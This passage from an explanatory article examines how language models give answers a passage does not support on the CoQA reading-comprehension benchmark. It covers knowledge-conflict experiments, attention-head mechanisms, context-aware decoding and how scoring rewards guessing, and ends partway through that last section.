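# Hallucination in reading comprehension: how language models give answers a passage does not support, and how this is measured on CoQA

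## The task, the CoQA dataset and what counts as an unsupported answer

In reading comprehension, a system receives a passage of text and answers a question about it. The answer has to come from the passage, not from prior knowledge of the subject. Language models usually do this, but sometimes they return an answer that the passage contradicts or does not contain. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. They also use the word for false statements that a model makes without a passage, which is a different failure and needs different tests.

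Many systems in use also answer questions from a supplied text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents for those relevant to a user's question, and a language model answers from the results. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short texts, as the ideal case of such a system, equivalent to one where the search always finds the right document. A model's wrong answers on CoQA therefore cannot be due to a failed search.

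*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) opens with a passage about Jessica, who is turning 80. Her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh are coming to visit. A reader can answer the question "How old would she be?" by copying "80" from the passage. Another question asks how many visitors she expects. The passage doesn't state the number, so the reader has to count the visitors to answer "Three".

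### Picking a span and writing an answer

A system can arrive at "80" in two ways. An extractive model, or span picker, copies a stretch of the passage word for word. It computes how likely the answer is to start and to end at each position in the passage, then outputs the most likely stretch. Because even its wrong answers are copied from the passage, it cannot give "Three" as the number of Jessica's visitors or name a person who is not in the story.

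A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Deng and colleagues put this in the standard notation. Passage and question together form a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₖ, and the model produces each further token xᵢ from the distribution

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

that is, from a probability for every token in its vocabulary, conditioned on everything that comes before. The program picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the sequence and computes the next distribution. It goes on until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

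That formula treats the passage like any other text in the condition. The passage shifts the probabilities, often very strongly, but it removes no words from the vocabulary, so "79" or "Margaret" keeps some probability unless the operator cuts off the unlikely end of the distribution. Suppose that after the question about Jessica's age a model gives "80" a probability of 0.95 and "79" a probability of 0.02. With plain random draws, it will answer "79" about once in fifty tries. Each token also becomes part of the condition for the next one, so a wrong first word changes what is likely to follow, and the model tends to finish the sentence that word began.

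In current practice, the model receives the whole task as a single string. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces one such prompt for CoQA. It starts with a line announcing stories and questions about them, followed by a story about a little white kitten named Cotton and a question about Cotton's color. It ends with the word "Answer:", which the model is expected to continue with "white". The prompt contains no instruction to use only the story and none about what to do if the story has no answer, so the model has to infer how to do the task from the pattern.

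CoQA's first results show how much the choice of method mattered for 2018 systems. Reddy and colleagues trained several models and scored them from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the annotators' answers. The last two columns of the table use the development set, the data kept for tuning, and cover only questions whose answer is "yes" or a date or time.

| System | How it answers | Test F1 | "Yes" answers | Dates and times |
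|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | writes from its vocabulary | 26.3 | 69.6 | 13.7 |
| PGNet | writes, and can copy passage words | 44.1 | 69.9 | 50.2 |
| DrQA | picks a span | 52.6 | 7.9 | 79.0 |
| DrQA + PGNet | picks a span, then rewrites it | 65.1 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Augmented DrQA | picks a span, "yes" or "no" | 65.4 | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Human | | 88.8 | 95.6 | 91.5 |

The plain generator scored lowest. Reddy and colleagues observed that it produced frequent answers whether or not they appeared in the passage, and the breakdown of scores fits this. Guessing "yes" is often right in a dataset with many yes-or-no questions, while guessing a date hardly ever is. PGNet, the pointer-generator network, can also copy words from the passage instead of always generating them from its general vocabulary. That change alone raised the score by 17.8 points and more than tripled the score on dates. DrQA,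 the span picker, did even better on dates but failed almost completely on "yes" answers, because the word is seldom in the passage. As a crude fix, the researchers added the words "yes" and "no" to the end of every passage so that the model could select them, and the score rose by 12.8 points.

The 2018 generator was a small recurrent network without large-scale training on general text, and F1 counts shared words, so it does not directly measure whether the passage supports an answer. The scores therefore don't establish that writing an answer is worse than picking one from the passage. Still, today's language models produce text the same way as the system in the top row. They do it much better because training has made their probabilities depend on the passage far more precisely, but nothing in the procedure restricts them to the passage.

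### How annotators made the dataset

Reddy and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. One worker asked questions about a passage and the other answered them. Both could see the passage and the conversation so far. When the questioner typed a word that was already in the passage, the software suggested a paraphrase. This mattered because models of that period relied heavily on finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

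The answerer first highlighted a span of the passage as evidence, called the rationale. The software copied that span into the answer box, and the answerer then edited it into a natural reply. For the question "Did she plan to have any visitors?", the rationale is the clause about Annie coming over, and the answer is "Yes". About 78 percent of answers contain at least one edit, though this includes edits as small as a changed capital letter or an added punctuation mark. Every answer comes with its evidence, except where the answerer found no answer in the passage and wrote "unknown". Systems do not get the rationales at test time.

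CoQA contains 127,000 questions in about 8,000 conversations, each based on one passage. The passages average 271 words and come from seven domains: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science. The researchers kept the Reddit and science passages out of the training data to test systems on unfamiliar kinds of text. Conversations average 15 turns, and most questions make sense only if the reader knows the earlier ones. Questions average 5.5 words and answers 2.7.

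Since people word the same answer differently, the researchers collected three more answers for every question in the development and test sets. An answer that strays from the original may make the next question senseless, so they asked new workers to predict the original answers. Each worker answered a question, saw the original answer, judged whether the two agreed, and then moved on to the next question. In a pilot, this raised the agreement between humans by 5.4 points of F1. However, the four reference answers to a question are not four independent readings of the passage, since three of them come from people who were trying to reproduce the first. If the first answerer misread something, the others had a reason to give the same wrong answer.

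In CoQA, 33.2 percent of answers are not spans of the passage. In a sample of 100 conversations, nearly four fifths of these answers were just "yes" or "no", 14.3 percent were spans with small changes for fluency, such as "an ax" for "the heavy ax", 5.1 percent involved counting, and 1.8 percent were choices between options named in the question. Over the whole dataset, 19.8 percent of answers are "yes" or "no". *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) also judged that the three datasets gave only weak coverage of answers that depart from the passage's wording. CoQA therefore mostly tests short facts and is of little use for studying long answers, where a model has much more room to add things.

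Only 1.3 percent of the questions in CoQA are unanswerable, compared with a third of those in SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions on Wikipedia articles. Few CoQA questions therefore test whether a model invents an answer when the passage does not contain one.

### Scores since 2018

When CoQA came out, the best system's F1 score was 23.4 points below the human score of 88.8. BERT, a network trained on a broad range of text before any training on CoQA, appeared in November 2018, and by early January 2019 the best score was 82.8. The leaderboard on the dataset's website, Stanford NLP's *CoQA*, lists the first score above the human one on March 29, 2019, when a combination of models from Microsoft researchers reached 89.4. A system from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology reached 90.7 that September. WeChatAI tied it in April 2020, and the leaderboard has no entries after May 2020.

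A system trained on CoQA's own conversations learns the annotators' habits along with the task, such as how short their answers are, when they drop an article and when they reply with just "yes". Matching those habits raises its F1 score, so a high score is a narrower achievement than it looks. A person who understands the passage perfectly but words the answer differently loses points.

More recent scores mostly come from developers who use CoQA as one of many tests for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes OlmoBaseEval, a collection of benchmark suites meant to guide decisions during a base model's development. *Byte Language Models* (2026) takes its question-answering tests, including CoQA, from the Olmo 3 suite for base models. These tests use a set of given answers instead of having the model write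 its own. For each candidate answer, the program adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens, then selects the answer with the highest sum. Accuracy measured this way rises from 67.5 percent for the smallest model to 82.8 percent for the best model with 3 billion parameters.

None of these figures can be compared directly with the leaderboard scores. In the choosing format, the model only ranks candidate answers, so it can't introduce a claim of its own. A high score is good evidence that the model prefers the right answer to the wrong ones on the list, but poor evidence of what it would have written. These models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what the strongest systems can do.

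Researchers now also use CoQA to study how to detect hallucinations. *CHORD* (2026), for example, includes it because the model has to extract its answer from a story and cannot rely only on what it learned in training. For detection, the overall score matters less than the individual wrong answers, and someone has to decide which of them count as hallucinations.

### Supported, contradicting and added answers

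An answer is supported if the passage, read together with the conversation so far, entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the answer. A one-word answer cannot be accepted or rejected on its own, so the first step is to combine the question and answer into a full statement. For example, "Three" becomes "Jessica is expecting three visitors". The passage entails this statement, so the answer is supported.

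A longer answer may make several claims. "Three, and Annie is bringing a cake" makes two, and the passage entails only the one about the number. An answer is unsupported if it makes even one claim that the passage does not entail.

A claim can fail the test in two ways. If a model answers that Jessica is expecting two visitors, the claim conflicts with the passage. This is a contradicting answer, which the research literature calls an intrinsic hallucination. If the model answers that Annie is bringing a cake, the passage neither states this nor rules it out. This is an added answer, or extrinsic hallucination. As long as the passage is accurate, a contradicting answer must be false, but an added answer may be true.

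It is hard to decide how strictly to take "must accept". Reddy and colleagues analyzed 150 questions and found that 27.2 percent had no cue in the wording of the rationale and required common sense. In one story, a girl finds a noodle that looks like a stick man, keeps "him" and names her new friend Joey. The reference answer to the question "Is Joey male or female?" is "Male". Nearly every reader would accept this answer, though a logician could object that the passage does not strictly prove it, and a definition that counted it as a hallucination would be useless. Entailment therefore has to include the ordinary knowledge that any reader brings to a text.

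That concession makes some answers hard to judge, such as a "yes" to the question "Is Melanie Annie's mother?" In the passage, Melanie is Jessica's daughter and Annie is Jessica's granddaughter, but Jessica may have other children, and the sentences about the visitors don't settle whose child Annie is. "Yes" is a natural guess, but it is an added answer, though a hurried annotator might well accept it. Careful people can disagree over such cases, which limits how exact any count of unsupported answers can be.

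An abstention is a reply that the passage does not give the answer. It is not a hallucination, because it makes no claim about Jessica, but it is a mistake when the passage does contain the answer.

People often describe hallucinated answers as confident, but the word has two meanings. In ordinary speech, a confident answer is one stated without hedging, such as "79" rather than "perhaps 79". In technical work, confidence usually means the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If "79" has a probability of 0.35 and "80" has 0.33, a program that always takes the most probable token will print only "79", and the reader can't tell that the probabilities were close. A model may also assign a very high probability to a hedged answer, such as "I think she is turning 80".

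A supported answer can also have a low probability, because the probability is split between different wordings, such as "80", "eighty" and "She is turning 80". Below, "confident" has its ordinary sense of expressing no doubt. Nearly every answer on CoQA is confident in this sense, because a reply of two or three words has no room to express doubt.

### Matching the reference, being supported and being true

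We can ask whether the passage supports an answer, whether the answer matches the reference answer that a human annotator wrote for the dataset, and whether it is true. People confuse these three properties because an answer that has one usually has the others.

To distinguish them, suppose that Jessica is a real woman turning 79, and that the passage comes from a local newspaper whose reporter got her age wrong. Suppose also that Annie is the daughter of Melanie's brother, but the newspaper left this out and an annotator guessed wrong.

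| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | Matches? | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old would she be? | 80 | 80 | yes | yes | no |
| How old would she be? | 80 | 79 | no | no (contradicting) | yes |
| Who is coming? | Annie, Melanie and Josh | Her granddaughter, her daughter and her son-in-law | hardly, by shared words | yes | yes |
| Is Melanie Annie's mother? | Yes | Yes | yes | no (added) | no |

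In the second row, the model's answer counts as unsupported even though it gives the true age, because the passage gives a different one. People resist this judgement, but someone who asks what a document contains, such as a lawyer with a contract, needs to know what it says, errors included. A model that silently corrects the text has failed at this task, even though the correction would deserve praise in another. The ideal reply would give the passage's figure and mention the doubt.

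The answer in the third row is correct, and the fault is in the measure. Counting shared words does not show that the answer agrees with the reference, though a person or a good language model would recognize that it does.

CoQA contains real cases like the one in the last row. Reddy and colleagues print an abridged passage on the founding of anthropological societies, with a question about whether the American Anthropological Association was an evolutionist organization. The reference answer is "Yes", and the rationale is a sentence stating that most of these societies were evolutionist. The printed text names only one "notable exception" but does not rule out others, so the Association could be another. The annotator made a reasonable guess, and a model that makes the same guess matches the reference exactly, even though the printed text does not entail the answer.

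The copy of CoQA on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains a plainer error. One of its news stories reports that a tree trimmer, beaten after his truck struck a child, is now breathing on his own. The reference answer to the question "Did the kid live?" is "yes, able to breathe on his own". The child may well have lived, but the evidence in the answer comes from the passage's description of the man. A few cases like these don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that support cannot be defined as agreement with a reference answer.

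### A date from the wrong event

Models make the same kind of mistake. Deng and colleagues, who developed a hallucination detector named SpikeScore, describe a model answering questions about a CoQA passage on the Vatican Library. When asked when the Secret Archives were moved from the rest of the library, the model answered "2014".

This answer contradicts the passage, in which the archives left the library at the beginning of the 17th century, some four hundred years before the model's date. The year 2014 does appear in the passage, as the start of the library's project to put its manuscripts online. An earlier question in the same conversation, visible in the Hugging Face copy, asks what was started in 2014, and the reference answer is "a project".

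The unsupported answer "2014" does appear in the passage, so a check that only looked for the answer's words in the text would accept it. A span picker, which can only copy from the passage, could have made the same mistake. The passage has to support the full statement, "the Secret Archives were moved in 2014", and not just contain the date. Copying protects against invented names and numbers, but not against attaching a real number to the wrong event.

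SpikeScore continues the conversation with stock prompts such as "Great! Continue." and measures how sharply a hallucination score jumps from turn to turn. At the tenth turn, the model defended 2014 by saying that the library had begun to put material online that year. At the eleventh, after a prompt to analyze the matter systematically, it gave the early 17th century and noted the contradiction. At the twelfth, it went back to 2014, arguing that "moved" could mean moved online. The model could evidently produce the right date, so its first answer was not due to missing information. The researchers picked this one conversation to illustrate their method, and it does not show how often models behave this way.

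Here "2014" fails all three standards, because it does not match the reference, the passage contradicts it, and it is false. The labels behind the SpikeScore results, however, depend only on whether an answer matches the reference. Deng and colleagues call an answer "truthful" if it agrees in meaning with the reference answer and "hallucinated" if it does not. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the labels, and gave it the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the passage. If a model answered "Yes" to the question about the American Anthropological Association, GPT-4o would probably label the answer truthful, because the reference is also "Yes" and the input does not include the sentence about the majority of societies.

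## Answers taken from training instead of the passage

The model that dated the Vatican move to 2014 took its answer from the wrong part of the passage, but other unsupported answers come from what a model learned in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a text stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two". That was correct until the 2022 final, and the researchers attributed the mistake partly to outdated training data.

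Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the passage supports a different answer from the one a model learned in training. A language model has no separate step for resolving such conflicts. Given only the question, it might assign "Two" a probability of 0.9 because many older texts give that number. If adding the passage lowers "Two" to 0.6 and raises "Three" from 0.1 to 0.4, the passage has a large effect, but "Two" is still the most probable answer.

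The passage and the model's training usually support the same answer, so researchers usually can't tell from the answer which one the model used. To find out, they have to create cases where the two disagree.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages using a method called entity substitution. For questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, a program replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset's other answers. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, for example, the program replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan".

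The researchers asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War, once with each version of the passage. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original. Given the edited passage, the model could still answer "Germany", switch to "Taiwan", or say something else. The edited passage supports only "Taiwan" and contradicts "Germany", even though "Germany" is true.

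The memorization ratio summarizes the outcome:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of questions that the model answers with the original entity and p_s the share that it answers with the substitute. Suppose that out of 100 questions a model gives the original answer 17 times and the substitute 47 times. Then M = 17 / (17 + 47) = 0.27, or 27 percent. These are the percentages that Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, cite from the original experiment.

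The formula leaves out the other 36 answers, so a ratio of 27 percent doesn't mean that the model followed the passage in the remaining 73 percent of cases. Longpre and colleagues read a sample of 40 such answers. Some were correct but worded differently, so their strict scoring rejected them, but nearly half were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. After an edit, one passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Evidently, a model given an implausible passage can abandon its memorized answer without adopting the one in the passage.

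The main model was T5, a Google model that writes its answers, fine-tuned (trained further) on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions with Wikipedia passages. It rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases. A version trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news stories, returned to the original in up to 75 percent. The ratio also grew with model size. On questions like those in the training data, it rose from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion. A model that picks its answer from the text of the passage almost never returned the original answer, since the edited passage no longer contained it, but it picked some third answer at least 15 percent of the time.

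For one T5 model, the ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from its own training set but only 1.5 percent on questions whose answers never appeared in that set. Most of what the experiment measured was therefore recall of answers from fine-tuning rather than general knowledge of the world. The edits were also imperfect, since human readers picked out the intended answer in 82 percent of the edited passages, compared with 91 percent of the originals.

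Longpre and colleagues also added edited passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. This reduced the ratio on familiar questions from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. Accuracy on unedited NewsQA passages, which the model had not trained on, rose by 4.4 points.

### Evidence during training

Chen and colleagues suspected that the high ratios came from poor evidence during training. Longpre's T5 was trained with one retrieved passage per question, and a single passage often lacks the answer. When it does, training rewards the model for producing an answer that is not in the text.

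They repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can read up to 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in all of them. When they trained it on one passage per question, the passage contained the answer 48.5 percent of the time and the memorization ratio was 14.1 percent. With 100 passages, at least one contained the answer 88.7 percent of the time, and the ratio fell to 3.6 percent. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8 to 8.5 percent.

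A system trained on 100 passages but tested on one had a ratio of 1.5 percent, so the number of passages at test time was not the cause. The ratio depended instead on training, where the text nearly always contained the answer and copying it was usually correct. By the same reasoning, a model fine-tuned on CoQA should learn to rely on the passage, since almost every question there has an answer in the text. But most models that researchers now test on CoQA have not been fine-tuned on it, and their behavior comes from much more varied data.

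### Newer models and other influences

A simpler test puts the false statement in a single sentence. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital, which produced about 63,000 prompts. Models gave the real capital, such as "Warsaw", more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones.

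In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book. Larger models again relied more on memory, partly because small models don't know many of the facts. The link with frequency disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. When the researchers replaced the bare false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim, all 31 models gave the passage's answer more often. But rewording the question could change how often a model answered from memory by as much as 95 percentage points, so a rate measured with one prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general.

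A single false sentence in the text usually overrides what a commercial model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* with 450 questions, mostly about the makers and genres of creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer from the text 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. When the model had already answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 dropped to about 85 percent, and to about 71 percent for the best-known facts.

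The instruction made the largest difference. In a further test with 100 of these questions, all five models gave the text's answer every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they did so between 6 and 71 percent of the time. The false sentence answered the question directly, so the models had little to interpret. The results therefore show that strong models can put a short text above what they know, but not how reliably they find an answer spread over several paragraphs.

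FaithEval, a benchmark whose results come later, also uses counterfactual passages. All such tests force a conflict, and an ordinary passage rarely contains one.

### MemoReason: the same questions about real and invented things

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, asked more broadly whether it helps a model to be familiar with the subject of a passage. They took 100 introductions from Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and turned each into a template in which names, dates and numbers could be replaced. Each template has 12 questions, 1,200 in total. Some ask for a fact stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or another inference.

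The researchers generated ten fictitious variants from each template. Rules kept the text coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties and events stayed in order. A real passage and its variants therefore require the same reasoning steps and differ only in how familiar their content is. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-answer pairs. The researchers instructed the models to use only the document and to reply that the answer could not be determined if the document did not contain it.

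Nine models answered all the questions. For reasoning questions about invented passages, the last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that repeated the answer from the real version.

| Model | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, invented (%) | Drop (points) | Errors repeating the real answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
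| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The drops are larger on reasoning questions whose answer changes with the names and numbers. All nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on these questions, and every loss was statistically significant. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. Even on questions that only require finding a stated fact, all nine models did worse with invented content when the answer changed, and six of those drops were statistically significant.

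When models answered questions about invented passages incorrectly, they almost never gave the real-world answer, which would be the typical mistake if memory simply overrode the text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, got 325 of 3,000 reasoning answers about such passages wrong, and only about 2 percent of those errors repeated the real fact. Invented names may give a model nothing to recall the fact by, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on passages that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share of errors that repeated the real answer stayed between 2.0 and 3.2 percent.

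Familiar content therefore seems to help a model read, and its absence causes mistakes that don't come from recalling the old answer. It is unclear why familiar content helps. Invented names such as "Velanthor" may be harder to keep track of, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points on questions with unchanged answers when only the numbers and dates were new. The researchers also checked, for one model, whether passages with more common names showed a larger drop, and found no clear relationship.

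MemoReason doesn't refute the entity-substitution results, because the conditions were different. Longpre and colleagues changed one entity and left the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer, and their models had often seen the question in training. The MemoReason models were newer and were explicitly told to use the document. They may still show some of the older effect when only some entities are replaced. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.9 percent with 80 percent of the entities replaced, then rose to 92.3 percent when all of them were. Six of seven models showed such a recovery, but it was less than a point and could be chance.

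A third of the questions asked for something the document did not contain, so the correct response was to abstain. If models answer such questions from their training data, they should abstain more often when the subject is invented, because the training data contains nothing about it. The results were mixed. On unanswerable reasoning questions, accuracy with invented content rose by 4.2 points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 2.3 for Gemma-4-26B, but fell by 5.5 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. Most other changes, including a 1.9-point fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6, were too small to distinguish from chance.

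### Copying heads and stored facts

The models in these experiments are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Both add their results to the token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Facts learned in training and information from the passage can therefore both affect the same logits.

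Jin, Cao and colleagues traced this process in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, using prompts stating that the capital of France is Rome (*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, 2024). They disabled one component at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed. In the early layers, feed-forward networks add related facts to the tokens for "France". Information about the question then moves to the last token. In the later layers, some attention heads (memory heads) retrieve "Paris" from the stored facts, while others (context heads) copy "Rome" from the prompt.

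When they then removed context heads from eight models, the share of answers drawn from memory rose from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Removing memory heads instead raised the share drawn from the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Yu and colleagues got a similar result by changing a single head in Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. When they multiplied that head's output by a negative number, the model gave the prompt's city 88 percent of the time and the memorized one 4 percent. They had less success getting the model to give the memorized city more often.

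These interventions show that the heads affect the answer, but the division into two kinds has not held up. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found heads in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, whose effect depends on how the conflict is worded. Removing one of them raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when the false claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the claim came in a coherent paragraph. The effects of changing several components also do not simply add up. With coherent paragraphs, changing the best three components raised the probability of the memorized answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

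*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) adds that heads which seem to resist false statements also weaken true statements in the prompt, so they suppress copying in general rather than detect falsehood. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the MemoReason team, identified a few neurons in the last layer that also suppress copying, though their effect was small. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, disabling 12 of them changed only 0.4 percent of the memory-based answers, and 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither source, to the answer in the prompt.

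It is also easier to make a model copy an answer from the passage than recall one from training. For each of three small models, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, averaged the internal activations for sentences relevant to a question and for sentences irrelevant to it. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was answering. Pushing a model toward copying worked at several positions in the prompt. Pushing it toward recall took ten times the strength, worked only at the misleading word and made the output less fluent.

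Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer and from prompts about a single fact. It explains how a model can give a remembered answer instead of the one in the passage, but it doesn't yet allow anyone to tell from the internals of a large commercial model whether a particular answer about a story came from the passage or from training.

### Context-aware decoding

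Shi and colleagues found a way to weaken memory without looking inside the model. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without. The second run shows what the model would say from memory. The program then chooses the next token y from

softmax[(1 + α) · logit(y | passage, question) − α · logit(y | question)],

where both runs also include the part of the answer written so far. Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0, the formula gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, each token gets the weight

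P(with passage) × [P(with passage) / P(without passage)]^α,

and the program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Take the World Cup question again, with only two possible words and α = 1. Here is what happens to the probabilities from the start of this section:

| Word | Without passage | With passage | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.2 |
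| Three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 0.8 |

The answer switches to "Three", because the passage made that word four times as likely.

This also works as a causal test. The passage, the question and the model's parameters stay the same, and the program only gives less weight to the answers the model would give without the passage. If the answer then changes to the one in the passage, the passage was already influencing the model, but memory outweighed it. On NQ-Swap, a dataset built by entity substitution, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. Not all of the remaining errors come from memory, since the model scored only 23.8 percent on the unedited passages, where memory and the passage rarely conflict. The larger version of FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0 percent on NQ-Swap without the method and gained only 4.1 points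 with it.

The formula does not account for whether the passage is true. If a passage wrongly credited a country with three World Cups instead of two, the formula would replace a true answer with a false one that the passage supports. The method therefore makes answers worse for someone who wants the truth from unreliable documents.

Context-aware decoding can also damage answers when the passage agrees with what the model learned in training. For FLAN-T5, it lowered accuracy on unedited passages from 85.5 to 82.5 percent. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage names Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly both with and without it. With context-aware decoding, the model answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died. This is probably because "Michael Gambon" was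 already so likely from memory that the passage could hardly raise its probability, while the mention of the first actor made "Richard Harris" relatively more likely.

In another example, the model correctly answered without the passage that the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979. Given a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered "1978", and context-aware decoding did not help. As with the Vatican date, the model attached a real date to the wrong event, and giving the passage more weight cannot fix that. AdaCAD and CoCoA, two variants that adjust α at each token, gave the same wrong answers in both examples. Tao and Agrawal's method avoided them by using the prediction made without the passage whenever that prediction is confident and the passage barely changes it.

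### Stories, Wikipedia and news in CoQA

The substitution experiments used Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA, not CoQA, so their rates don't carry over directly. How much a model could recall from training depends on the type of passage. General knowledge doesn't include the age of the fictional Jessica or the color of Cotton the kitten, so a wrong answer about them must come from a misreading, a guess or a habit such as giving kittens typical colors. CHORD uses CoQA because a model cannot rely only on what it learned in training, and that reason fits these stories well.

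It fits the Wikipedia passages much less well. A large model has probably learned a good deal about the Vatican Library in training. News stories also describe real people and events, and they go out of date. If an old article gives someone's job at the time, a model may answer with a later job instead. The NewsQA results show that a model can rely more on memory than on the passage for news, but that model had been fine-tuned on NewsQA itself. Literature is somewhere in between, since training data may contain many copies of a famous novel.

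Unedited CoQA passages, though, usually agree with what a model learned in training. A recalled answer is still supported if it follows from the passage, so recall will often raise a score. It leads to unsupported answers mainly when the passage is wrong or outdated, or leaves out something the model learned. CoQA has also been public since 2018, so a model may have been trained on the passages together with their reference answers. It could then recall answers even to questions about the children's stories, and a correct answer would be weaker evidence that the model used the passage.

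A fair test of how often models answer from training would replace entities in CoQA's Wikipedia and news passages, and change the later questions and answers in each conversation to match. Comparing accuracy on stories and Wikipedia passages would not measure this, because the two differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. If the MemoReason results apply here, stories about invented characters leave models less to recall but are also slightly harder to read.

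## Answers given when the passage contains none

Suppose a passage gives Jessica's age but not her granddaughter Annie's, and someone asks a model how old Annie is. The model should reply that the passage doesn't say, but it may well reply "12". Annie is fictional, so this answer comes from the form of the question rather than from memory. In most text, a question that begins "How old is" is followed by a number, and some numbers are more likely for a granddaughter than others. To abstain, the model has to give abstention a higher probability than any of those numbers, and the way developers score their models discourages this.

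### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention. Even a guess with a 2 percent chance of being right scores 0.02 points on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam in which students have no reason to leave a blank. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so they keep favoring models that guess, even if they would prefer ones that admit uncertainty. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

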